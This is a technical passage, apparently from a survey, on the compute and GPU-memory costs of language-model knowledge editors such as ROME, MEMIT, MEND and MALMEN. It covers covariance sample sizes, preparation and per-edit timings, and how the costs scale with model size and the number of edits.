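| $2d_k$ | 85.9 | 90.1 | 71.5 |
| $3d_k$ | 86.0 | 90.3 | 76.1 |
| $4d_k$ | 85.5 | 90.4 | 76.9 |
| $10d_k$ | 85.1 | 90.2 | 78.7 |
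| About 44 million | 84.2 | 90.2 | 77.6 |

On the two GPT models, sampling twice as many keys as each key has dimensions was enough to match the full sample. For GPT-J that is about 33,000 keys, or less than 0.08% of the original number. Llama 2 needed more, and with very small batches its matrix was sometimes not invertible, apparently because its keys were too similar. Gupta and colleagues had to add a small stabilising term.

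### Why the minimum fails

An estimate of $C$ can be invertible and still poorly represent the keys that ordinary text produces. In the two-dimensional example from the section on ROME, the old matrix is the identity and the true $C$ has 4 and 1 on its diagonal. If an edit has to raise the first output by 2 for the key $(1, 0.1)$, ROME with the true $C$ adds $(1.92, 0.77)$ to the first row of the old matrix, and the average squared disturbance to ordinary outputs is 15.4.

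Now suppose the sample contained hardly any text that used the second axis, so the estimate there is 0.01 instead of 1. Changes along that axis then appear to disturb almost nothing, so ROME adds $(0.4, 16)$. The edit still works perfectly for that exact key, but the disturbance rises to about 257. A slightly different key, such as the key for the same name in another sentence, can also now produce a very different output.

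Statistics gives a rough idea of the size of this error. If the keys were independent and normally distributed with mean zero, the inverse of a covariance matrix estimated from $n$ of them would on average be too large by the factor

$$\frac{n}{n - d_k - 1}$$

This factor is about 2 for $n = 2d_k$ and 1.1 for $n = 10d_k$, and it grows without limit as $n$ approaches $d_k + 1$. In MEMIT, doubling the inverse has the same effect as halving $\lambda$, the setting that weighs old associations against new ones. Real keys are neither independent nor normally distributed, but the GPT-2 XL results fit this pattern. With $2d_k$ keys instead of 44 million, efficacy rose from 96.9% to 99.8% and generalisation from 86.5% to 94.3%, while specificity fell from 72.9% to 69.9%. The smaller sample therefore probably scored better overall because it acted like a lower $\lambda$, and lowering $\lambda$ with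 the full sample might score as well.

The overall score also doesn't fully reflect the damage to neighbouring facts. For single MEMIT edits on GPT-J, specificity was 80.3% with the full sample, 67.8% with $2d_k$ keys and 74.9% with $10d_k$. Specificity fell less for single EMMET edits on the same model, which Gupta and colleagues treat as equivalent to ROME. It was 77.6% with the full sample, 71.8% with $2d_k$ keys and 76.6% with $10d_k$.

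Gupta and colleagues recommend a sample size of ten times the key length, which is 0.25% of the original sample for Llama 2 and 0.37% for GPT-J. If the time shrinks in proportion, preparation falls from 40 hours to about 6 minutes for Llama 2, and from 36 hours to about 8 minutes for GPT-J. This agrees with their own estimate of a few minutes. They tested only single edits and separate batches, so the smaller sample could still cause problems when edits accumulate. They also did not check whether it affects the model's other abilities.

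Sampling more text doesn't always make $C$ invertible. Yao and colleagues could not invert the matrix for OPT-13B, an open model with 13 billion parameters. They used a least-squares approximation instead, and ROME's efficacy on zsRE was 22% and MEMIT's 8%, compared with 99% and 77% on the larger GPT-NeoX. They do not say why the matrix was singular, but one possible cause is OPT's ReLU function, because a neuron that never activates leaves a row of zeros in $C$, however large the sample.

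### Training MEND's hypernetwork

MEND needs a dataset of edits instead of a covariance matrix. For the GPT models, Mitchell and colleagues built about 68,000 pairs of a Wikipedia passage and a continuation. The question-answering and fact-checking datasets were of similar size. MEND also needs rephrasings and plausible new answers. The rephrasings came from translating each question into another language and back. For zsRE, another language model proposed the answers and people filtered them.

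Training ran for at most 500,000 steps with a batch size of 10, stopping early if the loss on 500 validation examples had not improved for 20,000 steps. Mitchell and colleagues report that this takes less than a day on a single GPU, even for models with more than 10 billion parameters. They used an RTX Titan or an A40, and ran the largest T5 model at 16-bit precision so that it would fit.

Training for the largest models presumably stopped well short of the maximum of 500,000 steps, since fitting that many into a day would leave less than 0.18 seconds for each. Yao and colleagues report that training MEND on zsRE took a little over 7 hours and used more than 60 GB of GPU memory.

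With the original sample size, MEND's preparation was therefore shorter than MEMIT's on a model like GPT-J, even though MEMIT is described as needing no training. With Gupta and colleagues' smaller sample, MEMIT's preparation is shorter. MEMIT then also has simpler requirements, because it can use any ordinary text.

### When does the preparation have to start again?

A new base model requires both kinds of preparation again. The entries of $C$ describe how particular neurons in one model behave together, and those neurons do not correspond to another model's neurons, even if the matrices have the same shape. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that one MEND editor could in theory learn to edit several base models, which would spread the training compute across them, but they did not test this.

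Whether fine-tuning changes $C$ depends on which layers it updates. The keys in layer 8 depend only on the weights before that layer's down-projection matrix, so if fine-tuning changes only later layers, $C$ stays the same for any given text. If it changes earlier layers, the old matrix becomes an approximation, and recomputing it from a small sample is probably easier than measuring how good the approximation is. Fine-tuning can also change which layers are best to edit, and any newly chosen layers need their own matrices.

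Fine-tuning is more likely to affect MEND because the hypernetwork's input $u$ depends on the earlier layers and $\delta$ on the later ones, so a change almost anywhere in the model can alter its inputs. A different kind of edit may also require new training. In the ROME experiments, MEND did much better on zsRE after training on that dataset than after training on general text. The covariance matrix doesn't depend on the edits, so one person can compute it and share it with everyone who uses the same model.

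The edits themselves also change the model. This has little effect on ROME's statistics, because changing a down-projection matrix doesn't change the keys that enter it. The matrix $C$ for the same text therefore stays the same however many facts ROME writes into its one layer. In MEMIT, however, an edit in layer 3 changes the keys in layers 4 to 8. Its code collects the new facts' keys again after updating each layer but keeps the covariance matrices from the unedited model, so these matrices become slightly more outdated with every batch.

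MEND depends most on the original weights. Its hypernetwork was trained to transform the unedited model's gradients, and each edit moves the model further from that state. Yao and colleagues found that MEND worked well for one edit but significantly worse by the tenth in a sequence, and they attribute the decline to this drift.

### How many edits justify the preparation?

The table shows the preparation time for GPT-J divided by the number of edits. The small-sample figure is calculated for $10d_k$ keys, assuming preparation time falls in proportion to the number of keys. The MEND figure is based on the 7 hours reported by Yao and colleagues, who don't say which model that was for.

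| Preparation | Total | Per edit, 10 edits | Per edit, 1,000 edits | Per edit, 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, full sample | 6 hours | 36 minutes | 22 seconds | 2.2 seconds |
| MEMIT, full sample | 36 hours | 3.6 hours | 130 seconds | 13 seconds |
| MEMIT, small sample | 8 minutes | 48 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 0.05 seconds |
| MEND | 7 hours | 42 minutes | 25 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

Meng and colleagues' batch of 10,000 MEMIT edits took about 7.4 hours, or 2.7 seconds per edit. Preparation with the full sample would make up 83% of the total time even for a batch of that size, compared with less than 2% with the small sample. The small sample is therefore the better choice for correcting only a handful of facts, unless a finished matrix is already available.

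MEND can make up for its training time only through faster edits. In Yao and colleagues' timings, it was about 14.7 seconds faster per edit than ROME. If ROME spends 6 hours on its covariance matrix, MEND's training takes only an hour longer, and MEND catches up after about 245 edits. If ROME uses the small sample, which should take little more than a minute for one layer, MEND needs about 1,700 edits to catch up. These estimates are rough because they combine timings from different hardware.

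A research group that tests thousands of edits, each from the original weights, could easily reach 1,700, but MEND declines too early for a deployed model that keeps its edits to get that far. Retraining the hypernetwork after every ten edits would restore its starting conditions, but each retraining takes 7 hours, which would add 42 minutes to each edit. Recomputing MEMIT's matrices from the small sample at the same interval would add 48 seconds.

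When the computation happens matters as well as how long it takes. An operator can train MEND overnight, before any correction is needed, and then make the first edit in a fraction of a second. ROME and MEMIT have to run a search for each new fact after it arrives, even if their covariance matrices are already computed.

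## Where does GPU memory go during an edit, and how does it grow with model size?

For a single short fact, most of the memory goes to the model's weights. The search for a target vector and the linear solve both need memory on top of that, but not at the same time. MEMIT finishes its searches before it computes the first weight change, and the program can free the activations by then. Peak memory is therefore closer to

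$$M_{peak} \approx M_{weights} + M_{copies} + \max(M_{search},\ M_{solve})$$

than to the sum of every item. $M_{copies}$ is a backup of the matrices about to change, which the released MEMIT code makes so that it can restore them later. In the estimates below, a gigabyte is a billion bytes.

### Weights

Each weight takes 4 bytes in 32-bit precision and 2 bytes in 16-bit. GPT-J has 6.05 billion weights, so it needs 24.2 GB in 32-bit or 12.1 GB in 16-bit before editing starts. MEMIT's backup of six down-projection matrices adds 1.6 GB in 32-bit.

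Full fine-tuning needs far more memory than these edits. It stores a gradient for every weight, and the common Adam optimiser adds two running averages per weight, which brings the total to 16 bytes per weight, or 97 GB for GPT-J. ROME and MEMIT avoid this because their gradient descent adjusts only one vector of 4,096 numbers at a time.

### Buffered activations

Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, give a formula for the activations that one transformer block must store during training at 16-bit precision. For $T$ tokens in total, in prompts of $t$ tokens each, with hidden width $d$ and $H$ attention heads, it is

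$$T\,(34d + 5Ht)\ \text{bytes}$$

Of the $34d$ bytes per token, attention uses $11d$, the MLP layer $19d$ and the normalisation steps $4d$. The term with $Ht$ is the memory for the attention scores, which link every token in a prompt to every other.

ROME needs only about half of this memory per block because its weights are frozen. The gradient for a matrix $W$ is $\delta u^\top$, which requires the stored input $u$, but the gradient passed down to earlier layers is $W^\top\delta$, which doesn't. ROME can therefore discard the inputs to the four weight matrices, which make up $14d$ of the total. Another $2d$ is for dropout, a training technique that sets random entries to zero, which editors turn off. The remaining $18d$ consists of the vectors that attention compares and combines, the inputs to the MLP's nonlinear function and the inputs to the normalisation steps.

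ROME also needs no activations from below the edited layer. The trial vector enters the network there, so nothing lower down can affect its gradient. With $n$ blocks above the edited layer, the search stores about

$$M_{act} \approx n\,T\,(18d + 2Ht)\ \text{bytes}$$

in 16-bit, and twice that in 32-bit. ROME edits layer 5 in GPT-J, whose layers run from 0 to 27, which leaves 22 blocks above. Suppose the search uses 20 prompts with random prefixes and one neutral prompt, padded to 25 tokens each, or 525 tokens in all. The activations then take 0.86 GB in 16-bit or 1.7 GB in 32-bit. MEMIT places its target at layer 8, so it has only 19 blocks to store.

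Even this is more than the calculation requires. In a model that reads left to right, the trial vector can't affect tokens before the subject's last one, so their activations affect its gradient only where later tokens attend to them. Standard software stores activations for whole blocks of tokens anyway. It may also compute the nonlinear function in several small steps and store the intermediate results, which pushes actual memory use above the formula's estimate.

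### Output logits

The model's last step produces one score, or logit, for every entry in its vocabulary at every token. GPT-J has 50,400 entries, so 525 tokens produce 26 million logits, or 0.11 GB in 32-bit. Llama 3 has 128,256 entries, so the same number of tokens takes 0.27 GB. Computing the loss and its gradient can require two or three arrays of this size at once. A program could compute logits only where the answer appears, since most other positions don't affect the loss.

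### The covariance matrix and the linear solve

In 32-bit precision, the key covariance matrix $C$ for an MLP layer of inner width $d_k$ takes

$$4d_k^2\ \text{bytes}$$

For GPT-J, which has an inner width of 16,384, the key covariance matrix takes 1.07 GB per layer, or 6.4 GB for the six layers MEMIT edits. Each covariance matrix is four times as large as the down-projection matrix it is used to edit.

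The GPU doesn't need all six at once. The released MEMIT code keeps them in the computer's main memory and moves one at a time to the GPU. But it then converts the numbers to 64-bit for the solve, which takes 8 bytes per entry. At the worst moment, the GPU holds the original $C$ in 32-bit and three matrices of the same shape in 64-bit: $\lambda C$, $KK^\top$ and their sum. That makes

$$M_{solve} \approx (4 + 3 \times 8)\,d_k^2 = 28\,d_k^2\ \text{bytes}$$

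or 7.5 GB for GPT-J, several times as much as the activations from the search. ROME's code does something cheaper. It inverts $C$ once, stores the inverse in 32-bit and reuses it for every fact.

MEMIT could do much the same by using the second form of its update, $R\,(I + K^\top C_0^{-1}K)^{-1}K^\top C_0^{-1}$, which needs a stored inverse of $C_0$ and a new solve with only one row per fact. For a batch of 100 facts, the solve uses a 100-by-100 matrix, so the GPU would need little more than the 1.07 GB for the inverse. The drawback is that any numerical error in the stored inverse would carry over into every edit.

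### The same budget for larger models

The table compares GPT-J with two Llama models. The Llama MLP has three matrices and multiplies two intermediate vectors entry by entry. It has to store both vectors, which raises activation memory to about $28d$ bytes per token in each block. The activation figures assume 525 tokens and count every block, so they are upper limits for ROME and MEMIT. The total for $C$ assumes five edited layers in the Llama models.

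| Item | GPT-J (6B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Llama 3.1 (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 32 | 80 |
| Hidden width | 4,096 | 4,096 | 8,192 |
| MLP inner width | 16,384 | 14,336 | 28,672 |
| Weights, 16-bit | 12.1 GB | 16.1 GB | 141 GB |
| Weights, 32-bit | 24.2 GB | 32.1 GB | 282 GB |
| Activations, 16-bit | 1.1 GB | 1.9 GB | 9.5 GB |
| $C$, one layer, 32-bit | 1.07 GB | 0.82 GB | 3.29 GB |
| $C$, all edited layers | 6.4 GB | 4.1 GB | 16.4 GB |
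| Peak of the solve | 7.5 GB | 5.8 GB | 23 GB |

Llama 3.1 70B has twice the MLP inner width of Llama 3 8B, so its covariance matrix $C$ is four times as large. Llama 3 8B has more weights than GPT-J but a smaller $C$, because its MLP layers are narrower.

The weights still grow faster than $C$, since larger models have more layers as well as wider ones. The solve takes 62% as much memory as the 16-bit weights in GPT-J, 36% in Llama 3 8B and 16% in the 70-billion-parameter model. Engineers can spread a large model's weights over several GPUs, but the solve, as written, has to fit on one. Two 80 GB GPUs can hold the 70-billion-parameter model in 16-bit, but the 19 GB left over is less than the solve needs. For Llama 3.1 405B, with an inner width of 53,248, the solve alone would take 79 GB.

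Meng and colleagues reached this limit at a smaller size with GPT-NeoX. They fitted GPT-J on one 48 GB card, but for GPT-NeoX they needed a second, slightly smaller card to do the editing while the first held the model in 16-bit precision. By the formulas above, the weights take 41 GB and the solve takes 17 GB, so together they exceed the 48 GB card's memory by 10 GB.

### The hypernetwork

To apply an edit, MEND needs little memory beyond the model's weights. In GPT-style models, it backpropagates through only the last three blocks, processes few tokens for a single question, and uses no covariance matrix. The two editor networks for GPT-J take 1.3 GB in 32-bit precision at the rank Tan and colleagues used.

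Training takes more memory. The hypernetwork's weights, gradients and optimiser averages take up 5 GB. Temporary edited versions of six matrices, with a gradient for each, take up another 3.2 GB. With GPT-J in 32-bit, the total is about 32 GB before activations. This is consistent with the experiments by Mitchell and colleagues. Their 48 GB card could hold GPT-J in 32-bit but not the largest T5 model, whose weights alone would have filled it.

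KE's memory use is similar. ENN trains the base model itself, so it stores each weight's current value, its gradient, two optimiser averages (if it uses Adam) and a copy of its original value, a total of 20 bytes per weight. It also stores activations for the whole network, even when the edit will change only the last layers.

| Model | Frozen weights (MEND, KE) | ENN, before activations |
|---|---|---|
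| BART-base (139M) | 0.6 GB | 2.8 GB |
| GPT-Neo (2.7B) | 11 GB | 54 GB |
| GPT-J (6B) | 24 GB | 121 GB |
| T5-XXL (11B) | 44 GB | 220 GB |

These are estimates from parameter counts, but they agree with what Mitchell and colleagues found. ENN's measured memory use rose much faster with model size than that of MEND or KE, and ENN did not fit in memory for models with 2.7 billion or more parameters. Halving the precision did not help because it made ENN's training numerically unstable.

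### What researchers have measured

*MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) reports peak memory for a batch of 100 edits on one A100, a data-centre GPU. The paper's own method, also called MetaKE, refines each target vector by simulating how much of it the later weight update will achieve. The paper also tests AlphaEdit, a variant of MEMIT that restricts updates to directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. The table shows the results on CounterFact. Its last row is an estimate for MEMIT, calculated from the formulas above.

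| Editor | GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | GPT-J (6B) | Llama 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 9.9 | 28.9 | 34.3 |
| MEMIT | 12.6 | 31.6 | 36.8 |
| MetaKE | 11.3 | 35.1 | 38.0 |
| MEMIT, estimated | 7.1 | 31.0 | 36.4 |

The estimate sums the memory for 32-bit weights, the backup and the solve, in the binary gigabytes that GPU tools usually report, which are about 7% larger than decimal gigabytes. Liu and colleagues don't state the precision or the unit, but 16-bit weights would leave about 13 GB unexplained for GPT-J and 16 GB for Llama 3.

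The close match for GPT-J and Llama 3 may be partly luck. For GPT-2 XL, the estimate is more than 5 GB too low, so something other than the solve must cause the peak there, perhaps a large batch of prompts. AlphaEdit uses 2.5 to 2.7 GB less than MEMIT on all three models. If that difference came from a solve that needs less memory, it should be much smaller on GPT-2 XL, whose covariance matrix is less than a sixth the size of GPT-J's. Probably, weights account for most of the total on the larger models, and several gigabytes depend on how the software is written.

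Other reports support this. In *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing*, Xu, Ma and colleagues needed a little over 40 GB to edit Llama 2 7B, whether they used MEND, ROME or MEMIT. GPT-2 XL needed roughly 30% as much, about 12 GB, which is close to Liu and colleagues' figure for MEMIT. Since such different algorithms needed similar amounts, most of the memory probably goes to what they share, which is the loaded model and the passes through it.

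Yet 40 GB for Llama 2 7B is more than Liu and colleagues measured for the larger Llama 3 8B. The 32-bit weights of Llama 2 7B take 27 GB, and the backup and solve add only about 4 GB. Much of the rest could come from how PyTorch, the library that runs most of these editors, manages memory. It keeps freed memory for later use instead of returning it to the GPU straight away, so a monitoring tool that counts this reserve shows more than the edit needs.

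Yao and colleagues also found that most editors used similar amounts of memory. The exception was MEND, which needed more than 60 GB for training. If that figure is for GPT-J, it is nearly twice the estimate above and more than Mitchell and colleagues' cards could hold. A second 32-bit copy of the model would account for most of the difference, though longer or larger training batches might too. In any case, MEND needs this memory only for its one-off training, so the figure is a poor guide to the memory needed for an edit.

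### Do activations dominate?

In a standard transformer, each block has about $12d^2$ weights, which take $24d^2$ bytes in 16-bit. Frozen-weight activations take about $18dT$ bytes, if the attention scores are small enough to ignore. The ratio between them is

$$\frac{18dT}{24d^2} = \frac{3T}{4d}$$

For GPT-J and 525 tokens, activations take just under 10% as much memory as the weights. They would match the weights only at around 5,500 tokens, or about 220 prompts of 25 tokens processed together. Activations grow in proportion to the model's width and weights grow with its square, so activations matter relatively less in wider models. With a hidden width of 8,192, it would take about 11,000 tokens for activations to match the weights. The common explanation that editing uses so much memory because of backpropagation is therefore mostly wrong for one short fact on a data-centre GPU.

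Activations take up more memory relative to the weights under other conditions. Longer texts add tokens, and any stored attention scores grow with the square of the prompt's length. Running the searches for many facts in parallel multiplies the token count $T$. Heavily compressed weights, as on a phone, take less memory. Training the whole network loses the savings from frozen weights, so activations need the full $34d$ again.

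A program can also lose those savings by accident. If it doesn't mark the weights as frozen, it may store a gradient for every one of them, which takes as much memory as the weights themselves. This may have happened to Xu and colleagues, who needed about 60 GB to fine-tune Llama 2 7B, although their method changes only one layer. In 32-bit, the weights and a full set of gradients take 54 GB, whereas one layer's gradient and optimiser averages should have added less than 1 GB to the weights. They don't break the 60 GB down, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

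### Gradient checkpointing

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by repeating some of the computation. The forward pass stores only the hidden state that enters each block, and the backward pass recomputes everything else one block at a time.

With checkpointing, ROME on GPT-J would need $22 \times 2d = 44d$ bytes per token for the stored hidden states and another $18d$ for the block being recomputed, compared with $22 \times 18d = 396d$ without checkpointing. This would shrink the activations from 0.86 GB to about 0.13 GB, but every search step would need an extra forward pass. A backward pass through frozen weights takes about as much work as a forward pass, so each step would take roughly 50% longer.

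Checkpointing saves too little memory to justify the extra computation when the weights take 12 or 24 GB. It is even less worthwhile for MEMIT on GPT-J, where memory use peaks during the solve. It makes more sense for training ENN, or for any editor that processes long passages. Mitchell and colleagues did not use it in their measurements. They acknowledge that it could reduce ENN's memory use, but ENN would still need a lot of memory for its second copy of the model.

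### Lower precision

Storing the weights in 16-bit saves more memory than any other change (12 GB on GPT-J) and also halves the memory used by activations. It doesn't shrink the covariance matrix $C$. For GPT-NeoX, Meng and colleagues collected the keys in 16-bit but still stored $C$ in 32-bit.

The solve needs 64-bit precision because keys vary far more along some directions than others. The ratio of the largest variance to the smallest is the condition number of $C$, and it multiplies rounding errors. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits. If the condition number is ten million, a 32-bit solve can lose all of them, while a 64-bit solve starts with about sixteen and keeps about nine. The constant $\lambda$ doesn't reduce the condition number, since it scales every direction equally.

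Reduced precision can also damage the edit after the solve. The bfloat16 format, which many current models use, has only 8 significant binary digits, so a change smaller than about 0.2% of a weight can disappear in rounding. MEMIT spreads its edits over millions of weights in several layers, so many of its changes may be this small. One remedy is to keep only the edited matrices in 32-bit precision, which would add 0.8 GB to a 16-bit GPT-J for the six layers MEMIT edits.

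### Very large models and mixtures of experts

Published memory measurements cover much smaller models than companies now deploy. GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, is the largest model in the studies by Meng, Yao and their colleagues. Liu and colleagues edited Llama 2 13B in 2026 but measured memory only for models with up to 8 billion parameters. Figures for models with more than 20 billion parameters, including those above for Llama 3.1 70B and 405B, are therefore calculations rather than measurements.

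These measurements don't cover mixture-of-experts models either. Such a model replaces the MLP layer with many smaller ones, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. All the experts' weights normally have to be in memory, even though each token uses only a fraction of them.

Each expert has its own down-projection matrix and receives its own selection of keys. If an editor treats every expert as a separate memory, a layer with $E$ experts of inner width $w$ needs

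$$4Ew^2\ \text{bytes}$$

for its covariance matrices. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts of width 14,336 in each layer, so its matrices take 6.6 GB per layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts, but each is only 2,048 wide, and the total is 4.3 GB. One dense layer with the same combined width as DeepSeek-V3's experts would need 1,100 GB. Many small experts thus make the solve cheap, at 0.12 GB for each of DeepSeek-V3's.

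In a mixture-of-experts model, the weights are an even larger share of the total. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, which take 671 GB even at one byte each. Collecting the covariance matrices also requires more text, because each expert receives only some of the tokens. DeepSeek-V3's router picks 8 of 256 experts for each token, so it would take about 655,000 tokens to give an average expert ten times as many keys as its width, the sample size that Gupta and colleagues recommend for dense models. Experts that the router rarely picks would need more. Routing may be a bigger obstacle than memory, since a rephrased prompt could send the subject's last token to different experts and bypass the edit.

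## How do memory and time grow with the number of edits?

Editing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts for every editor. Memory usually needs to grow very little, because a program can process the facts a few at a time and keep only what the final weight change requires. The main exception is training a hypernetwork to make many edits at once.

For MEMIT and its relatives, the total time to write $n$ facts in batches of $B$ is approximately

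$$t \approx t_{prep} + n\,t_{fact} + \frac{n}{B}\,n_{layers}\,t_{solve}$$

Here $t_{prep}$ is the time to compute the covariance matrices (needed only once), $t_{fact}$ is the time to find one fact's target and keys, and $t_{solve}$ is the time to solve one linear system in one layer.

### What MEMIT stores for each fact

MEMIT's solve uses a matrix with one row for each entry in a key, so in GPT-J it has 16,384 rows however many facts are in the batch. Each extra fact adds only one key and one target, which together take $4 \times (16{,}384 + 4{,}096) = 81{,}920$ bytes per layer in 32-bit precision. For 10,000 facts, the keys take 0.66 GB and the targets 0.16 GB. MEMIT processes the layers one at a time, so the GPU never needs to hold the keys for all six at once.

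For 10,000 facts, the keys take 1.3 GB in the 64-bit solve, and the solution takes another 1.3 GB. This raises the solve's peak memory from 7.5 GB for a small batch to about 10 GB.

Even this growth is avoidable. The update formula $\Delta = RK^\top(C_0 + KK^\top)^{-1}$ uses the keys and residuals only through two sums over the facts:

$$KK^\top = \sum_i k_ik_i^\top, \qquad RK^\top = \sum_i r_ik_i^\top$$

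A program can add each fact's contribution to running sums and then discard the fact's key. The sums take 1.07 GB and 0.27 GB in 32-bit precision, however many facts they include. Sequential editors can protect earlier edits in the same way. In the formula that Liu and colleagues give for AlphaEdit, the keys of past edits appear only in such a sum, so the editor doesn't need to keep a growing list of them.

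### Runtimes for 10,000 edits

Meng and colleagues timed four methods on GPT-J with A6000 cards. The times exclude preparation:

| Editor | Time for 10,000 edits | Time per edit |
|---|---|---|
| MEND | 98 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| Fine-tuning, one layer | 29 minutes | 0.17 seconds |
| MEMIT | 7.44 hours | 2.7 seconds |
| ROME | 12.29 hours | 4.4 seconds |

MEND is the fastest because it doesn't search for a target, but its 10,000 edits had almost no effect on the model.

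MEMIT spent 6.54 hours finding targets and 0.90 hours inserting them. Meng and colleagues describe the matrix inversion as the most expensive part of the insertion, but a count of the arithmetic suggests otherwise. For keys of length $d_k$, forming $KK^\top$ and solving takes about

$$\tfrac{2}{3}d_k^3 + 4d_k^2n$$

operations per layer. The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of facts, overtaking the first at about 2,700 facts in GPT-J. For 10,000 facts and six layers, the total is 82 trillion operations. An A6000 is slow at 64-bit arithmetic but should still finish them in a few minutes. Much of the 54 minutes therefore probably went on running the prompts through the model again for every layer, which also takes time in proportion to the number of facts.

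### Searching for several targets at once

Meng and colleagues ran MEMIT's searches one after another, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits. They call the searches "embarrassingly parallel" because no search depends on another. Each of ROME's searches uses weights that already contain the earlier edits, so ROME has to run them one at a time.

Running searches in parallel takes more memory. One MEMIT search over 525 tokens stores about 1.5 GB of activations in 32-bit, by the formula in the previous section, plus a few tenths of a gigabyte for the output logits. With GPT-J in 32-bit, a 48 GB card would have room for about 12 searches at a time, and an 80 GB card for about 30.

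The time would probably not fall by a factor of 12 or 30, because the arithmetic stays the same and the gain comes from using parts of the GPU that would otherwise be idle. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026) reports timings for a different kind of editor, which trains the model on its own outputs. On an RTX 4090, a single edit to Qwen 2.5 7B took 569 seconds, while a batch of 90 took 55 seconds per edit, so the time per edit fell about tenfold rather than 90-fold.

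### Many small batches

A deployed model receives new facts over time, so its operator can't always wait for 10,000 of them. Smaller batches mean more solves. The table estimates the total solve time for 10,000 GPT-J edits on an A100, using its peak 64-bit speed of 9.7 trillion operations per second:

| Facts per batch | Solves, all layers | Minimum solve time |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 6 | 9 seconds |
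| 100 | 600 | 3 minutes |
| 1 | 60,000 | 5 hours |

Real solvers run below peak speed, so these times would be longer in practice. Reusing a stored inverse of $C_0$, as described in the previous section, would avoid most of this work. AlphaEdit's solve time also grows with the cube of the matrix width. *EvoEdit* (2025) uses a related approach to make that solve smaller, which made a sequence of 500 edits on an H100 between 1.98 and 3.53 times faster, depending on the model and the batch size. Repeated solves can thus take up a large share of the time in sequential editing, although solving takes up very little of it in one big batch.

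### Timings on newer GPUs

MEMIT's time per edit has changed little on more recent hardware. Liu and colleagues timed batches of 100 edits on an A100. Baser, Yeo and colleagues (*The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, 2026) looked for prompts that bring back the facts an edit has overwritten. Their H200 times include both writing 1,000 facts with MEMIT and training such a prompt, so they are upper limits for MEMIT alone. Xu and colleagues used an A800, and their times are approximate.

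| Source | GPU | Model | Edits | Time | Per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A100 | GPT-2 XL | 100 | 161–164 s | 1.6 s |
| Liu and colleagues | A100 | GPT-J | 100 | 293–299 s | 3.0 s |
| Liu and colleagues | A100 | Llama 3 8B | 100 | 365–688 s | 3.6–6.9 s |
| Baser and colleagues | H200 | GPT-2 XL | 1,000 | under 0.5 h | under 1.8 s |
| Baser and colleagues | H200 | GPT-J | 1,000 | under 0.7 h | under 2.5 s |
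| Baser and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3 8B | 1,000 | under 1.6 h | under 5.8 s |
| Xu and colleagues | A800 | Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 6 h | 22 s |

At the rate Liu and colleagues measured, 10,000 GPT-J edits would take about 8.3 hours, slightly longer than Meng and colleagues needed in 2022. This may be partly because the A100 has a lower peak speed than the A6000 in plain 32-bit arithmetic. It may also be because a search over a few short prompts probably leaves much of a large GPU idle. If so, running searches in parallel should help more on new cards than on old ones.

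Editing Llama 3 took nearly twice as long on CounterFact (688 seconds) as on zsRE (365 seconds), while the GPT-J times barely differed. Liu and colleagues don't explain this, but the searches may have needed more steps to reach their stopping point on CounterFact. Their timings also suggest that the searches take most of the time. Adding BLUE to AlphaEdit reduces the number of edited layers to two but requires a separate search for each layer. On Llama 3, this raised the time per batch from 325–462 seconds to 908–1,199 seconds.

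The much higher figure from Xu and colleagues is for edits made one at a time, so each needed its own set of solves. It may also include the time to test the model after each edit. In their experiments, MEND took about an hour for 1,000 edits, or 3.6 seconds each, which is hundreds of times longer per edit than in the 10,000-edit batch.

Preparation can still take longer than the edits themselves. Yang and colleagues measured 195.7 seconds per 100 edits for AlphaEdit on an RTX 6000 Ada, so 1,000 edits took about 33 minutes. Computing the covariance matrices and the projections derived from them took 10.8 hours, or 95% of the total time.

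The number of edits can change which editor looks faster. Eskandar and colleagues spread the time needed to compute MEMIT's covariance matrices for five layers over 600 edits. MEMIT then took 2.38 times as long per edit as their own editor, LOKI, on an A100, and 1.38 times as long on an H200. But when they excluded preparation time, LOKI, at 17.6 seconds per edit, was slower than most of the other editors. With enough edits, MEMIT would probably be faster per edit than LOKI.

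### Training a hypernetwork on many edits

Once trained, MEND can also make any number of edits in constant memory, because the program can add each token's update to a running sum and then discard the pair $(u, \delta)$ that produced it. The sums for six GPT-J matrices take 1.6 GB in 32-bit precision.

During training, however, the program can't discard the pairs. It can compute the loss only after combining all the updates. The backward pass then goes through the combined update into the hypernetwork, which requires every pair that went into the update.

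MEND edits six matrices in GPT-J, with a pair of 20,480 numbers for each. In 32-bit, one token therefore needs

$$6 \times 20{,}480 \times 4\ \text{bytes} = 491{,}520\ \text{bytes} \approx 0.49\ \text{MB}$$

The pairs take 0.6 GB for 125 edits of ten tokens each and 49 GB for 10,000 such edits, which is more than a 48 GB card can hold even without the model. The hypernetwork's intermediate results would add at least three times as much memory as the pairs take, by a rough count from its architecture.

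### MALMEN: combining updates by least squares

MALMEN (Massive Language Model Editing Network) addresses this memory problem as well as the interference between summed updates. Tan and colleagues kept MEND's hypernetwork but changed how its outputs become an edit. For token $t$, MEND's update alone would be $S_t = -\alpha\,\tilde\delta_t\tilde u_t^\top$, and it would change the layer's output for that token by

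$$d_t = S_tu_t = -\alpha\,(\tilde u_t^\top u_t)\,\tilde\delta_t$$

The bracket is a single number, so the program never has to build the full matrix $S_t$. MALMEN treats $d_t$ as the change that the final edit should produce for the input $u_t$. It collects the inputs as the columns of $U$ and the desired changes as the columns of $D$, and looks for one matrix $S$ that comes close to all of them:

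$$\text{minimise } \|SU - D\|^2 + \lambda\|S\|^2$$

The solution is

$$S = DU^\top(UU^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

This is MEMIT's batch formula with $D$ in place of the residuals and $\lambda I$ in place of $C_0$. MALMEN therefore needs no covariance matrix from ordinary text. It relies on the locality loss during training to protect unrelated answers, and learns a separate $\lambda$ for each layer.

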